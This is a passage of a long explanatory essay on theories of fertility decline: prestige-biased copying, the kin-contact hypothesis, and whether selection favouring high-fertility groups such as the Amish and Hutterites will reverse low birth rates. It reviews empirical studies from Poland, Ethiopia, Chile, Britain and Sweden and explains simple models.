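Here *f* is the fraction by which fertility falls when both parents accept contraception. It is halved because someone with a rare belief usually marries someone without it. *h* is the chance that a peer who accepts contraception persuades someone else to, before the effects of education and conformity. *p* is the share of people who prefer high education, *γ* is the strength of education's effect, and *ψ* is the strength of conformity.

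With the invented values *f* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2, *γ* = 1 and *ψ* = 0.4, acceptance shrinks by about 5 percent per generation if nobody prefers high education and grows by about 3 percent if 80 percent of people do. It holds steady when about 47 percent do.

Small families don't help education to spread in this model. Parents who value education and also limit births have fewer children to pass that value on to. In real life, small families may give education some help, because parents of two can afford more schooling for each child than parents of six.

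Colleran describes a version of this idea with several connected groups, in which a less educated group can start having smaller families through contact with a more educated one. Birth rates could then fall in a poor district well before its schools catch up.

These models leave out people who change their minds. In the model by Denton and colleagues, peers can persuade someone to accept contraception but never to reject it. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, report that one in five women who have used modern contraception stop while they still want to avoid pregnancy, most often because of side effects. Women who stop for this reason may warn their friends but still want a small family, so the small-family ideal could keep spreading while having less effect on births.

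### Neighbors' education in rural Poland

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, studied fertility in a part of rural Poland where wage labor was replacing peasant farming. They interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town. The communities were close together, shared a religion and ethnicity, and had modernized to similar degrees. Yet women who had finished having children averaged 3.0 children in one community and 4.8 in another.

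Women with more educated neighbors had fewer children, even after the researchers accounted for the women's own circumstances. This would not be expected if women considered only those circumstances. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, in a woman's own education went with 13 percent fewer children, while the same increase in her community's average education went with 18 percent fewer. The margins of error overlap, so the study is better evidence that neighbors' education matters than that it matters more than a woman's own. After adjusting for other differences, the predicted number of children was 3.25 in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

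Women without higher education had fewer children in places where more of their neighbors had it. They also had more educated friends there, though no fewer of those friends were relatives. The theory predicts this pattern for people who never get the prestigious careers.

Educated communities might also have better schools and jobs, which would give everyone a reason to invest more in each child. Colleran and colleagues adjusted for wealth, farming, involvement in the market economy and population density. They also reasoned that competition over children's prospects should affect educated women most, but found no significant sign of this. Still, 22 communities is a small sample, and women may have moved to places that suited the families they already wanted.

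In *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, Colleran and Mace (2015) used the same interviews to study contraception. The odds that a woman had used contraception were 88 percent higher if a sister had and 48 percent higher if another female relative had, and they rose with the number of her friends who had. A mother's use showed no such association, which suggests that women learned more from their own generation. But these associations may not reflect learning, because sisters share an upbringing, friends are often alike to begin with, and the analysis did not establish who started first.

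Women over 45 who had used some method of contraception averaged 3.6 children, compared with 4.0 for those who had used none. Natural methods, such as avoiding sex on fertile days, account for most of this difference. Women in more educated communities were more likely to use contraception, but no more likely to use the artificial methods that the Catholic Church discourages. If they were learning from educated neighbors, they seem to have adopted the idea that limiting births is good, but not any new device for doing so.

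### The first users in four Ethiopian villages

Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, studied whether and when 936 women in four villages first used modern contraception. The period ran from the earliest recorded use in 1995 until 2008, when about 19 percent of the women had tried it. The women named up to five close friends each, and so did most of their husbands. Alvergne and colleagues tested whether a woman was more likely to start using contraception in a given year if her friends, or the wives of her husband's friends, had already done so.

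Friends' use of contraception did little to improve predictions of whether a woman would start using it. Alvergne and colleagues gave more weight to friends who were popular, educated or wealthy, but this did not help either. Popular women were no more likely than others to use contraception. Each additional living child raised a woman's odds of starting by 43 percent, and having attended school roughly doubled them. The odds were 78 percent lower for Orthodox Christians than for Muslims.

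Friends' earlier use of contraception did not predict which women started next. This is stronger evidence against copying than the finding that about 86 percent of users started before any of the friends they had named. The women named fewer than three friends on average, so when one woman in ten had used contraception, about three-quarters of women would have had no user among their friends even if use were scattered at random.

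This doesn't rule out every kind of social learning. Women may have learned from teachers, health workers or religious leaders, who might not be among their five closest friends. Friends' contraceptive use also seemed to matter more to women who already had many children. Perhaps these women were already thinking about stopping having children, and a friend's experience gave them the information they needed.

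Alvergne and colleagues think prestige had little opportunity to favor small families in these villages. There were no jobs outside farming, so a woman could not get ahead by having fewer children. While contraception was still rare, copying respected people was more likely to preserve large families. Prestige bias therefore does not inherently lower births, and respected people can encourage different behavior. *Prestige and gender role ideology* found that both prestigious elders and urban men influenced young Tanzanian men's beliefs about gender, and those two groups might well disagree about how large a family should be.

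Contraceptive use is also an imperfect measure of a small-family norm. The Ethiopian women already had an average of 3.7 children when they first used contraception, and some may have wanted only to space out later births.

### Social position in Chile

Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera studied 6,802 Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022). The women were born between 1961 and 1970 and had children while the national birth rate was falling. The researchers ranked the women by social position, using education, income, health coverage and housing. They reasoned that if the middle groups were copying the top group, women just below the top should have children at about the same ages and intervals as women at the top.

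Women of higher position had fewer children, and those in the top group also timed their births differently. They tended to start having children in their early thirties and finish by about 37. Births were on average 3.1 years apart in the top decile, 3.9 in the fifth and 4.1 in the lowest. Varas Enríquez and colleagues concluded that women in the middle were probably not closely imitating those at the top.

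Their measure of birth intervals exaggerates the contrast, because it would make women with small families seem to space their births more closely even if everyone waited equally long. They divided the time between a woman's first and last births by her number of children, but there is one fewer interval than there are children. Two children born four years apart therefore get an average interval of two years, while four children, each born four years after the last, get an average of three.

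Women could also copy how many children elites have without copying when they have them. The shop assistant might have two children, like her teacher, but at 22 and 27, because she has no long training to finish first. The study is therefore evidence against women closely imitating both the number and timing of elite births, but not against the spread of a two-child ideal.

### Did educated people have small families first?

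The models don't explain why high-status people began having smaller families. Richerson and Boyd attribute the change to competition for careers. Overcoming Bias suggests that wealthy parents with few children could spend more on each, which raised the children's status and made the habits of small families look like those of successful people. This explanation may fit earlier centuries better.

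Elites have not always had fewer children. Vogl (2013), in *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development*, analyzed data from 48 developing countries. Before 1960, children from larger families had richer parents and got more education than children from smaller families. By the end of the century, both patterns had reversed. Richer parents must therefore have reduced their family size more than poorer parents did, as the theory requires. Rising average education in the parents' generation accounts for half of the reversal, while changes in women's work were unrelated to it. This counts against the idea that women's careers drove the change, though the theory also covers men who delay having children for their careers.

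Educated people may have started having smaller families first because they were the first to face conditions that later affected everyone, in which case others need not have copied them. Vogl's own explanation is based on rising economic returns to skills.

The recent fall in American fertility also doesn't look much like a trend spreading from more educated women to less educated ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels* reports that women with college degrees still have fewer children at every age, but that the 23 percent fall in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2025 was spread across education levels. The share of women who had never married also rose substantially among those with and without degrees. When groups change together, a shared cause is more plausible than one group slowly imitating another. However, small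 families were already normal in the United States by 2007, so these data provide little evidence about how they became normal.

### Copying other parents or competing with them

The main economic explanation is that parents choose between having more children and spending more on each. When good jobs require education, extra spending on a child brings a larger reward. Parents who could be earning high wages also give up more income when they spend time on childcare. Educated parents would feel both pressures strongly, and other parents would start having fewer children as their own children's prospects came to depend on schooling, even if they imitated no one.

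Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, tested this explanation against alternatives in rural Bangladesh. Medical News Today reports that they interviewed nearly 800 women and sorted 64 factors into three groups: falling child mortality, the economics of investing in children, and the cultural transmission of norms. Economic factors best explained both how many children women had and how many survived, but combinations of factors from different groups also mattered.

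This is the most direct comparison between the theories, and it favors the economic one. However, Colleran notes that researchers usually treat education as an economic factor, while Nurul Alam, who co-wrote the Bangladesh study, told the journalist Naimul Haq that educated women may also learn norms that favor fewer children. A study that compares women mainly by their own characteristics could also miss the kind of influence from neighbors that was found in Poland.

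Competition with other parents can lead a couple to have fewer children without changing how many they want. VCU's *Research paper examines link between education 'arms race' and fewer children* (2025) describes a 2025 paper in which the economists Lukas Mahler, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum argue that parents care how well their children do compared with others. If every family in a district pays for a tutor, no child moves up in the class rankings, but each family has less money for another child. According to the University of Mannheim's *More Pressure, Fewer Children* (2025), the study found that parents often want more children but feel they could not keep up with other parents' spending.

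Competition of this kind should leave many couples with fewer children than they want, whereas a spreading small-family norm should lower the number they want. Data from sub-Saharan Africa fit the norm explanation better. The Max Planck Society's *Women's education influences fertility rates in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes research by Saroja Adhikari and colleagues that used 138 surveys from 39 countries. Where average education was higher, women at each level of education had fewer children and considered a smaller family ideal. This isn't a perfect test, because people may lower their ideals to match what they can afford.

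### Prestige or numbers?

Even if less educated women learn from educated neighbors, prestige may not be the reason. Suppose a fifth of the women in a village have degrees and two children each, while the rest have five. A young woman who gives every neighbor equal weight will aim for an average of 4.4 children. If she gives women with degrees three times as much weight, she will aim for 3.7. Either way, she will want fewer children than she would in a village without graduates, so the Polish results fit both explanations.

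As in the toy model, equal weighting cannot make small families more common overall, and it would also pull the graduates toward larger families. Influence that runs only from more educated women to less educated ones would therefore be a better sign of prestige. Colleran and colleagues attribute the differences between communities to less educated women, but they found that the relationship between community education and fertility did not differ significantly between more and less educated women. They accept that prestige, conformity or random copying could explain their results.

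Alvergne and Stevens wrote in 2021 that there was still no direct causal evidence that prestige bias spreads small families. The Ethiopian study measured prestige and found no effect, but having fewer children brought no prestige in the villages it covered. A better test would be in a town where professionals had recently begun to have small families and most other people had not. If prestige matters, young people there should want fewer children than the families around them have on average, and the gap should be largest among those who most admire the professionals.

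## The kin-contact hypothesis of fertility decline

In 2005, the psychologists Lesley Newson, Tom Postmes, S. E. G. Lea and Paul Webley questioned the idea that small families spread because people copy prestigious professionals. They argued that it does not explain why communities that once admired the heads of large families came to admire schoolteachers instead, as *Do Data from Large Personal Networks Support Cultural Evolutionary Ideas...* (Stulp and Barrett, 2021) recounts. They proposed that fertility falls when people have less contact with relatives, an explanation that does not require an admired elite. People gain inclusive fitness when their relatives have children, so they tend to encourage relatives to have them, while friends and colleagues have no such interest. When people move away for work or school, they talk less with relatives, hear less encouragement, and pass on slightly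 weaker norms in favor of having children.

What relatives and friends say may differ only slightly in any one conversation, since both mostly repeat what their community already believes. But a mother discussing a job offer with her daughter is more likely than a colleague to think about grandchildren. Newson, Postmes and colleagues call this a "teaching" bias in *Influences on communication about reproduction* (2007) because it affects what people say, whereas prestige bias affects whom they listen to.

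They also suggest why people would let others influence a decision as important as having children. Human mothers often have several dependent children at once and need help to raise them, so a woman in a small community had to have children at times and in numbers that her helpers would accept. Following the group's views was fairly safe when many members were her relatives. The hypothesis combines cultural transmission with mismatch, because people now follow the views of groups whose members gain nothing from their having children.

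It makes four claims, which could be true or false separately:

1. Relatives speak more favorably about having children than other people do.
2. Modernization reduces the share of relatives in people's social networks.
3. Having fewer relatives in their networks leads people to have fewer children.
4. Norms go on changing for generations after networks have changed.

### Can a weak bias change a norm?

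Newson, Postmes and colleagues' 2006 draft of the paper sets out a model of the process. Let *p* be the share of adults who hold a large-family norm, and *A* the share of young people's learning about family size that comes from relatives. Relatives who hold a small-family norm still teach the large-family one with probability *b*<sub>K</sub>. Non-relatives who hold the large-family norm teach the small-family one with probability *b*<sub>N</sub>. If both kinds of people have equally many children, the share in the next generation is

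*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*A* *b*<sub>K</sub> − *p*(1 − *A*)*b*<sub>N</sub>

and it eventually settles at

*p*\* = *A* *b*<sub>K</sub>/[*A* *b*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *A*)*b*<sub>N</sub>]

When the two biases are equally strong, *p*\* equals *A*, so if relatives' share of the teaching falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, the share of adults with a large-family norm does too.

This result requires non-relatives to influence people toward small families. If they only pass on what they believe, *b*<sub>N</sub> is zero, and the large-family norm takes over however few relatives people have. Less encouragement from relatives would slow the norm's rise but could not make it decline. Newson and colleagues deny that unrelated people "spitefully encourage" each other to have fewer children, and suggest that groups of unrelated people develop norms around other goals, such as careers. That is plausible, but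 then losing contact with relatives is only part of the explanation, because something must also favor small families, as in the earlier toy model.

The change can also be slow. Suppose *A* has fallen to 20 percent. If both biases are 5 percent, the norm moves only 5 percent of the way to its new level each generation, and takes more than three hundred years to get halfway. If both are 20 percent, it gets halfway in about three generations.

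Differences in fertility also easily outweigh a weak bias. When people with the large-family norm have just 10 percent more children, the full model with 5 percent biases settles with 64 percent of adults holding that norm, instead of 20 percent. Newson and colleagues argue that even a small preference can have a large effect on a population over time, but in their model this is true only if the small-family norm reduces fertility very little.

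### Do relatives encourage childbearing more than friends do?

Newson and colleagues tested this with 379 women, mostly British, whom they recruited through the University of Exeter, libraries, websites and a BBC radio newsletter. Each woman read one of 16 stories in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the stories and her friend in the other half. Nicola was in her early twenties or early thirties, and in one of four situations:

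- happily married, with a successful career
- raising two stepsons with her husband
- married to a dying man whose baby she wanted
- single, and planning to raise a child alone

The participants wrote what they thought Barbara would say, then gave their own opinion of what Nicola should do.

Whether Barbara was Nicola's mother or her friend made no significant difference to the replies participants wrote for her. Writing as the mother affected only participants' own opinions, mainly by making them more cautious. When Nicola's husband was dying, the odds of favoring pregnancy were less than a third as high among women who had written as her mother as among those who had written as her friend. When Nicola was married and secure, the odds were about twice as high among the "mothers", but not significantly so. In a second analysis, which compared the dying man's wife with the single woman and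 grouped the opinions differently, Barbara's role made no significant difference.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that thinking as a mother changes how women judge a pregnancy, but little evidence that it changes what they say. This is a problem for the hypothesis because norms can spread only through what people say or do. Newson and colleagues suggest that participants writing as mothers held back their doubts out of sympathy. Real mothers may or may not do the same. Existing norms also had a much larger effect than Barbara's role. The odds that a reply told the single woman to go ahead were about a tenth of those for the dying man's wife, although both would raise a child alone.

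Stulp and Barrett surveyed 706 Dutch women aged 18 to 41 about their own relatives and friends. Each woman listed 25 people she had been in contact with during the past year. On a seven-point scale, the women rated the pressure to have children at an average of 4.2 from their parents and 4.0 from their friends. Women who felt pressure from one usually felt it from the other. The number of relatives in a woman's network made almost no difference to how much pressure she felt from her parents.

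The women could talk about having children with 41 percent of their friends but only 26 percent of their blood relatives. If most conversations about children are between friends, relatives have fewer chances to influence the norm, even if they are more encouraging when the subject comes up.

These results count against the hypothesis, but they don't refute it. The survey asked about pressure from parents but not other relatives, and some women may have taken "pressure" to mean nagging rather than encouragement. Women whose relatives were in closer contact with each other were also more likely to be able to talk to them about children. Colleran classes the hypothesis as an explanation of how low fertility begins, but the Netherlands has had small families for a long time, and Dutch parents today may have absorbed the small-family norm themselves. Tests in places where birth rates are only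 starting to fall would be more informative.

### Are relatives disappearing from people's networks?

Colleran (2020), in *Market integration reduces kin density in women's ego-networks in rural Poland*, examined whether family ties loosen as farming gives way to paid work. She used the same Polish interviews as the research on neighbors' education. Each woman named up to five women she was close to and could talk to about important matters. About 48 percent of those named were relatives.

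Colleran measured "kin density", the share of possible ties in a woman's network, including her own, that are kinship ties. Suppose a woman names five people, and three of them are her mother, her sister and her aunt. She and these three relatives are all related to each other, which makes six kinship ties out of a possible fifteen, or 40 percent. If she names her mother-in-law instead of her aunt, there are only four kinship ties, or 27 percent, although she still names three relatives. Colleran expects a woman's relatives to have more of a shared interest in her children when they are also related to each other.

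Women in communities that depended more on paid work had less kin-dense social networks. An increase of one standard deviation in a community's dependence on paid work was associated with 13 percent lower odds that any given possible kinship tie was present, and the same increase in a woman's own household's dependence with 11 percent lower odds. The networks were no smaller, so women seem to have had unrelated friends in place of relatives.

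This fits the hypothesis, but Colleran interviewed the women only once, so she compared communities at different stages of change rather than following networks over time. The communities that depended more on paid work were also more densely populated, and she could not separate the two influences. She measured only the women's ties to other women, and did not test whether women with fewer kinship ties had fewer children.

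Relatives also remain important in rich countries. The Dutch women's lists included an average of seven blood relatives, and in-laws or partners made up another tenth of the names. Colleran cites Canadian research in which people saw their relatives and close friends about as often in the 2000s as in the 1970s, and telephoned them more. Modern transport and telephones can help families stay in touch as well as separate them.

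### Do women with more relatives around them have more children?

The best evidence comes from a survey that followed British households over time. Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry...*, studied 1,590 childless women aged 16 to 40. Every two years between 1992 and 2003, the survey asked women to name their three closest friends outside the household, who could include relatives. Mathews and Sear checked whether each woman had her first child between nine and 27 months later, starting at nine months to exclude women who were already pregnant when surveyed.

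Women gave birth after 5 percent of the interviews in which they named no relatives, 10 percent of those in which they named one, and 15 percent of those in which they named two or three. Other factors, such as whether the women lived with a partner, explained some of this gap. After adjusting for these factors, Mathews and Sear found that each additional relative, up to two, was associated with a 21 percent higher chance of a first birth. Frequent contact with close friends in general made no difference, so sociability alone does not explain the result.

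In a second 2013 paper, *Family and Fertility*, Mathews and Sear used the same survey to study second births. The odds were higher for women whose relatives provided childcare and for women who had more close relatives they were in touch with on most days. The two associations seemed to be independent.

*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that studies in industrialized countries have linked family support to higher fertility, lower fertility and no difference in fertility, perhaps partly because they measured support and fertility in different ways. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* found that people whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 later had more children, but its results for siblings may reflect competition between them over inheritance or marriage partners.

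The Polish research on education also raises a difficulty for the hypothesis. Less educated women had fewer children if their neighbors were educated, but this does not seem to be because their social circles came to include fewer relatives.

### Advice or childcare?

Relatives might raise fertility by looking after children. The anthropologist Paul Turke suggested in 1989 that people judge how many children they can raise partly by how much help they expect, and that they have fewer when relatives move out of reach. Births could then fall without any change in norms. The Dutch survey fits Turke's explanation better than Newson's. Women could ask 54 percent of their blood relatives for help with childcare, compared with 37 percent of their friends, so relatives stood out more as helpers than as people to talk to about having children.

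Mathews and Sear tried to separate the two explanations by distance, because a sister 200 miles away can give advice by telephone but can't collect a child from school. Compared with women who named no relatives, women who had a close relative within 50 miles and were in touch on most days had a 48 percent higher chance of a first birth. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant if the relative lived farther away, or lived nearby but was in touch less often. This doesn't settle the question, because a relative who is nearby and in frequent contact can give both help and advice. The most useful comparison would be with women who had a relative far away but in touch on most days, and there were hardly any of them.

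In the second-birth study, contact seems to matter even apart from childcare, but the childcare data cover only the hours when the mother was at work. Frequent contact could therefore reflect other help, such as babysitting in the evening.

Women who want children may also move closer to their relatives, or call them more often, before becoming pregnant. The nine-month gap does not rule this out, since people often plan a family for years.

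Random assignment could address both problems. Researchers could hold two lotteries among childless adults who live far from their families, one for free nursery places for any children they have and the other for regular free video calls with relatives. If relatives raise fertility mainly by providing childcare, the nursery places should increase births and the calls should have little effect. If encouragement matters, the calls should increase births even among people who did not win a nursery place. The researchers would need to ask participants beforehand how many children they wanted, find out what relatives said and whether they sent money, and record births for at least a decade.

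Tests of the hypothesis would also need to allow for relatives who advise waiting to have children. Mathews and Sear reviewed four British studies in which living with parents made teenage pregnancy or an early first birth less likely. This is consistent with inclusive fitness theory, since a daughter who waits until she has a home and a reliable partner may raise more children successfully. But it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because encouragement from relatives counts as support for it, while discouragement can be explained as a matter of timing. Researchers should therefore say in advance when they expect relatives to favor having a child.

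### Do norms keep changing afterwards?

In the model, norms move gradually toward their new level, so they should still be changing long after people's networks have changed. Newson and Richerson (2009), in *Why Do People Become Modern?*, use this to explain why attitudes are still shifting in countries that industrialized several generations ago. They report that countries' positions in this process account for many of the cultural differences between them.

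The University of Exeter's *How industrial revolutions lead to cultural revolutions* (2008) gives the example of Estonia and Latvia, which began to develop at about the same time as Britain. Their people are much poorer than the British but share many of their ideas about sex and marriage, while some richer countries that developed later have more traditional values. Newson (2009), in *Cultural versus reproductive success*, found a similar pattern in the World Values Survey, which covers more than 70 countries. Where fertility began to fall more recently, people seemed to see having children as less of a disadvantage compared with remaining childless.

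These comparisons are good evidence that current income alone does not determine attitudes to family life. They are weaker evidence that contact with relatives does, because any norm that spreads gradually would have had longer to spread in countries where the change began earlier. Estonia, Latvia and Britain also share much European history. Using the date when fertility began to fall makes the test weaker still, since the spread of small families could itself have changed attitudes to children.

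If fertility differences are small, the model predicts that norms will change fastest just after a single, lasting drop in contact with relatives, and then more and more slowly. Rapid change several generations later would mean that contact had kept falling or that the change had another cause. Testing this would require records of how often people saw their relatives and how many children they thought proper, over the same several generations.

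## Whether selection will reverse the spread of small families

Some people will go on having large families however much norms change, and their children will make up a disproportionately large share of the next generation. If those children also tend to have large families, small families should eventually become rarer. This assumes that people with small families leave fewer descendants in the long run. A prosperous couple with two children might instead have enough surviving, well-off grandchildren to eventually leave more descendants than a poorer couple with five children.

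### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this possibility with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009, when nearly all the grandchildren and many of the great-grandchildren had been born.

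Growing up in a small family brought social advantages. People from families of one or two children got better marks at school, were more likely to enter university and had higher incomes than people from families of seven or more. The benefit was largest in families already high in social position. It also reached later generations, though it faded. The size of the family a person grew up in explained 2.0 percent of the variation in that person's own education, 1.1 percent in their children's and 0.3 percent in their grandchildren's.

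These advantages did not lead to more descendants. People in the Uppsala group had 1.7 children on average, and those with more children had more grandchildren. The relationship was nearly linear, even among the largest families. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up the future children that all living descendants could expect to have, weighted by each descendant's relatedness to that person. For example, a granddaughter who could expect one more child would add a quarter. This estimate correlated at 0.84 with a person's number of children and at 0.97 with their number of grandchildren.

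Earlier research reached similar conclusions, but it followed families only as far as the grandchildren and used less representative samples. The Swedish study counts only direct descendants, however, so it would miss a childless aunt's help to her nieces. It also compares different people, and if some families are more fertile for genetic reasons, their many grandchildren could hide a real disadvantage of growing up in a crowded home. But that disadvantage would have to be very large for two children to be the best number. The study is good evidence that small families lower genetic fitness in a rich welfare state, and selection can act on that difference in fitness.

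### Genes for larger families

When sex reliably led to children, a gene that made people want children had little effect on how many they had. Now that people can use contraception, such a gene can have a large effect. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews twin and family studies of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Among Danish women, the heritability of family size was near zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Most estimates for modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4. The genes involved might affect personality or the ability to attract a partner, as well as the desire for children.

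Children from large families outnumber children from small ones, so the average child has more siblings than the average family size suggests. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average two children, but the four children come from families that average 2.5. Collins and Page use this difference to predict how fertility will change:

rise in fertility per generation = *h*²(*θ* − *f*)

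Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *θ* is the average size of the family that children come from, and *h*² is heritability. Collins and Page assume a spread of family sizes in which *θ* is always one more than *f*. They set *h*² at 0.3, so once a country has completed its transition, its fertility rises by 0.3 children every thirty years.

Adding heritability to the United Nations' method raises projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman. In Europe, the projection rises from 1.83 to 2.46. Projected world population in 2100 rises from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

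Collins and Page acknowledge that the forecast assumes no new way of life that reduces births will arise. Countries where fertility has been low for decades should already show a steady rise of this kind, but they don't. Either the genetic effect is weaker than they assume or cultural and economic changes have been canceling it out. Heritability may also change when conditions do. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link between parents' and children's family size, whatever its cause, was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. Studies of other rich countries have mostly found that the link was stable or growing.

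### The Amish and the Hutterites

A group with its own norms can grow much faster than a gene can spread. The Amish are a Christian group who live mostly in the rural United States and restrict their use of modern technology. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, used records covering about 90 percent of the Amish and found that Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, compared with a national average of about 1.5. Stone and Anderson got almost the same result from two separate sources of data, so the figure is probably sound.

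Such a group's growth rate depends on how many of its children stay. If women average *n* children who survive to adulthood, a share *r* of those children stay, and nobody joins from outside, each generation is *nr*/2 times as large as the one before, so the group grows only if *nr* is greater than 2. A sect whose women average three such children will shrink by 10 percent per generation if only 60 percent of them stay, even though its birth rate is well above replacement.

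About 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish. With an average of 6.1 children, and ignoring early deaths, each generation is about 2.6 times as large as the last (6.1 × 0.85/2). Almost two-thirds of their children could leave without the population shrinking. Nearly all their growth comes from births; Anderson found only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200 and reports that it doubles about every 20 years. Ten more doublings would bring them to about 431 million in two centuries, more than the present population of the United States.

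The Hutterites, who farm in communal colonies, number about 58,000 in North America. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, they kept 98 percent of their children in the community into the 1970s, and retention is lower now but still high. Groups less separate from the surrounding society can lose a much smaller share of their children without shrinking. The Institute for Family Studies' *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide* estimates that religious Americans in general would need about 2.4 children each to make up for those who leave religion.

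The figure of 431 million is not a reliable forecast, because fertility can fall in high-fertility groups too. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) reports that in the Amish settlements around Geauga, Ohio, fertility fell closely in step with the national rate. The European Fertility Project used the Hutterites as its standard for people who don't limit births, but *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* found that in one branch, births within marriage peaked among women born in the late 1920s and then declined, especially among women in their thirties.

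It is also unclear what life among the Amish selects for. A comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a forum post about a book that predicts religious growth, suggests that those who stay may differ from those who leave more in their conformity and attachment to the community than in their wish for many children. Such people would have large families only while that was the community's norm. If farmland became too expensive, or the law required Amish children to stay in school longer, the norm could change, and the most loyal members would follow it. Anderson says researchers still lack rigorous statistical models of why fertility fell in some American groups but not in others.

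### Can new lifestyles keep fertility low?

Even if selection favors people who resist one reason for having few children, another may appear. In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modeled this by separating people's preferences, which they get from their parents, from their lifestyles, which they can pick up from anyone. As Colleran describes it, the model starts with 80 percent of people inclined toward a low-fertility lifestyle, but none of them live that way yet because there is nobody to learn it from. When such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among them and births fall. The remaining 20 percent keep having large families and pass on their preferences to their children, so fertility recovers after some generations.

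In a second version, people have several preferences, and new lifestyles keep appearing. A woman who has four children because she doesn't want a long career may have a daughter who would rather travel. Each new lifestyle attracts some of the people who weren't drawn to the previous one, so fertility can stay low.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much innovation this takes. Suppose that 20 percent of adults resist all existing low-fertility lifestyles and have 2.5 children each, while the rest have 1.5. If children take after their parents, resisters make up 29 percent of the next generation and 54 percent after three generations. To keep resisters at 20 percent, about a third of their children in every generation would have to adopt new low-fertility lifestyles. That is a lot, but longer education, paid careers for women and better contraception have all arrived within a few generations.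 Nobody knows whether such changes will continue.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasts the forecast by Collins and Page with a 2022 paper in the journal *Demography*, which argues that transmission from parent to child is not enough to guarantee growth. Growth requires *nr* > 2. Suppose women who favor large families average 2.6 children, 75 percent of those children keep the preference, and no one else adopts it. Then *nr* is 1.95, and the group slowly shrinks, even though a survey would still find that people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Growth could also fail if the most fertile groups themselves fell below two children per woman. They would then make up a growing share of a declining population.

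In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa use a model in which parents make an effort to pass on their own culture, and they reach the opposite conclusion. When the model is run with figures for the United States and the world, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows. A skeptical post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) notes that the simulations run for ten generations. Ten generations ago, no country had gone through the demographic transition, and few people would have predicted one.

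The models differ more in their assumptions about future values of *n* and *r* than in their accounts of how selection works. If the Amish keep their present values, growth will return, however slowly. If Geauga is typical and every group follows the national trend, it may not. The Institute for Family Studies found that fertility fell much more among nonreligious Americans than among the devout between 2007 and 2019, which gives some support to the first view.

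### Changing the norm on purpose

People might also try to reverse the decline without waiting for selection. In 2024, China introduced measures to make society "more conducive to raising children", and Russia banned "child-free propaganda" (Weil 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*). The Russian law targets cultural transmission by trying to stop people from learning that childlessness is an acceptable choice.

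The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen and the demographer Francesco Billari have predicted that politicians will eventually find policies that raise birth rates. As a reader of Overcoming Bias summarizes their reasoning, people in nearly all rich countries say they want more than 2.1 children on average but have fewer, so a party that helped them have more would gain votes. The same reader points out that even the countries that push such policies hardest remain below 2.1. The prediction also depends on people continuing to want more children than they have. If a small-family norm lowers the number they want, as seems to have happened in sub-Saharan Africa, parties will no longer gain votes this way.

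### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hanson thinks small families are one symptom of a wider problem. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (Overcoming Bias), he offers two explanations for falling fertility. One is mismatch, as when people pursue status through long education, which conflicts with having children. The other is that cultural evolution has weakened over the past few centuries, so it corrects mismatches more slowly and norms drift in harmful directions.

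In *Maladaptive Culture*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson explains why he thinks selection among societies has weakened. People can improve their fishing by copying whoever catches the most fish. They can't improve a norm that a whole society enforces in this way, because anyone who tries an alternative is punished before the results are in. Such norms improve only when societies with bad ones die out or lose members to societies with better ones. That requires many societies, separate enough to have different norms, and enough famines, epidemics and invasions to eliminate some of them. The modern world has fewer separate cultures and fewer such disasters. Meanwhile, activists and other reformers within each culture change its norms faster than ever, and Hanson sees no reason to expect these changes to be adaptive.

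Hanson has little evidence for how much selection has weakened. He asked five AI language models to estimate how much faster a healthy process would correct these mismatches and took the middle answer, about 5.5 times, which is only a guess. Random drift should also push some societies toward larger families, but fertility has fallen almost everywhere. Hanson could answer that the world's cultures are now so connected that they drift together, but shared economic changes would produce the same pattern. One of his readers also doubts that Japan reduced its birth rate just to copy Western values.

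Other readers object that high-fertility groups already provide the kind of selection Hanson says is missing, because some subcultures have many children, are growing, and will replace those that don't. This is a strong reply for fertility. A society may take centuries to discover that its form of government is harmful, but a norm that leaves people with few children reduces the number of people raised to follow it in every generation.

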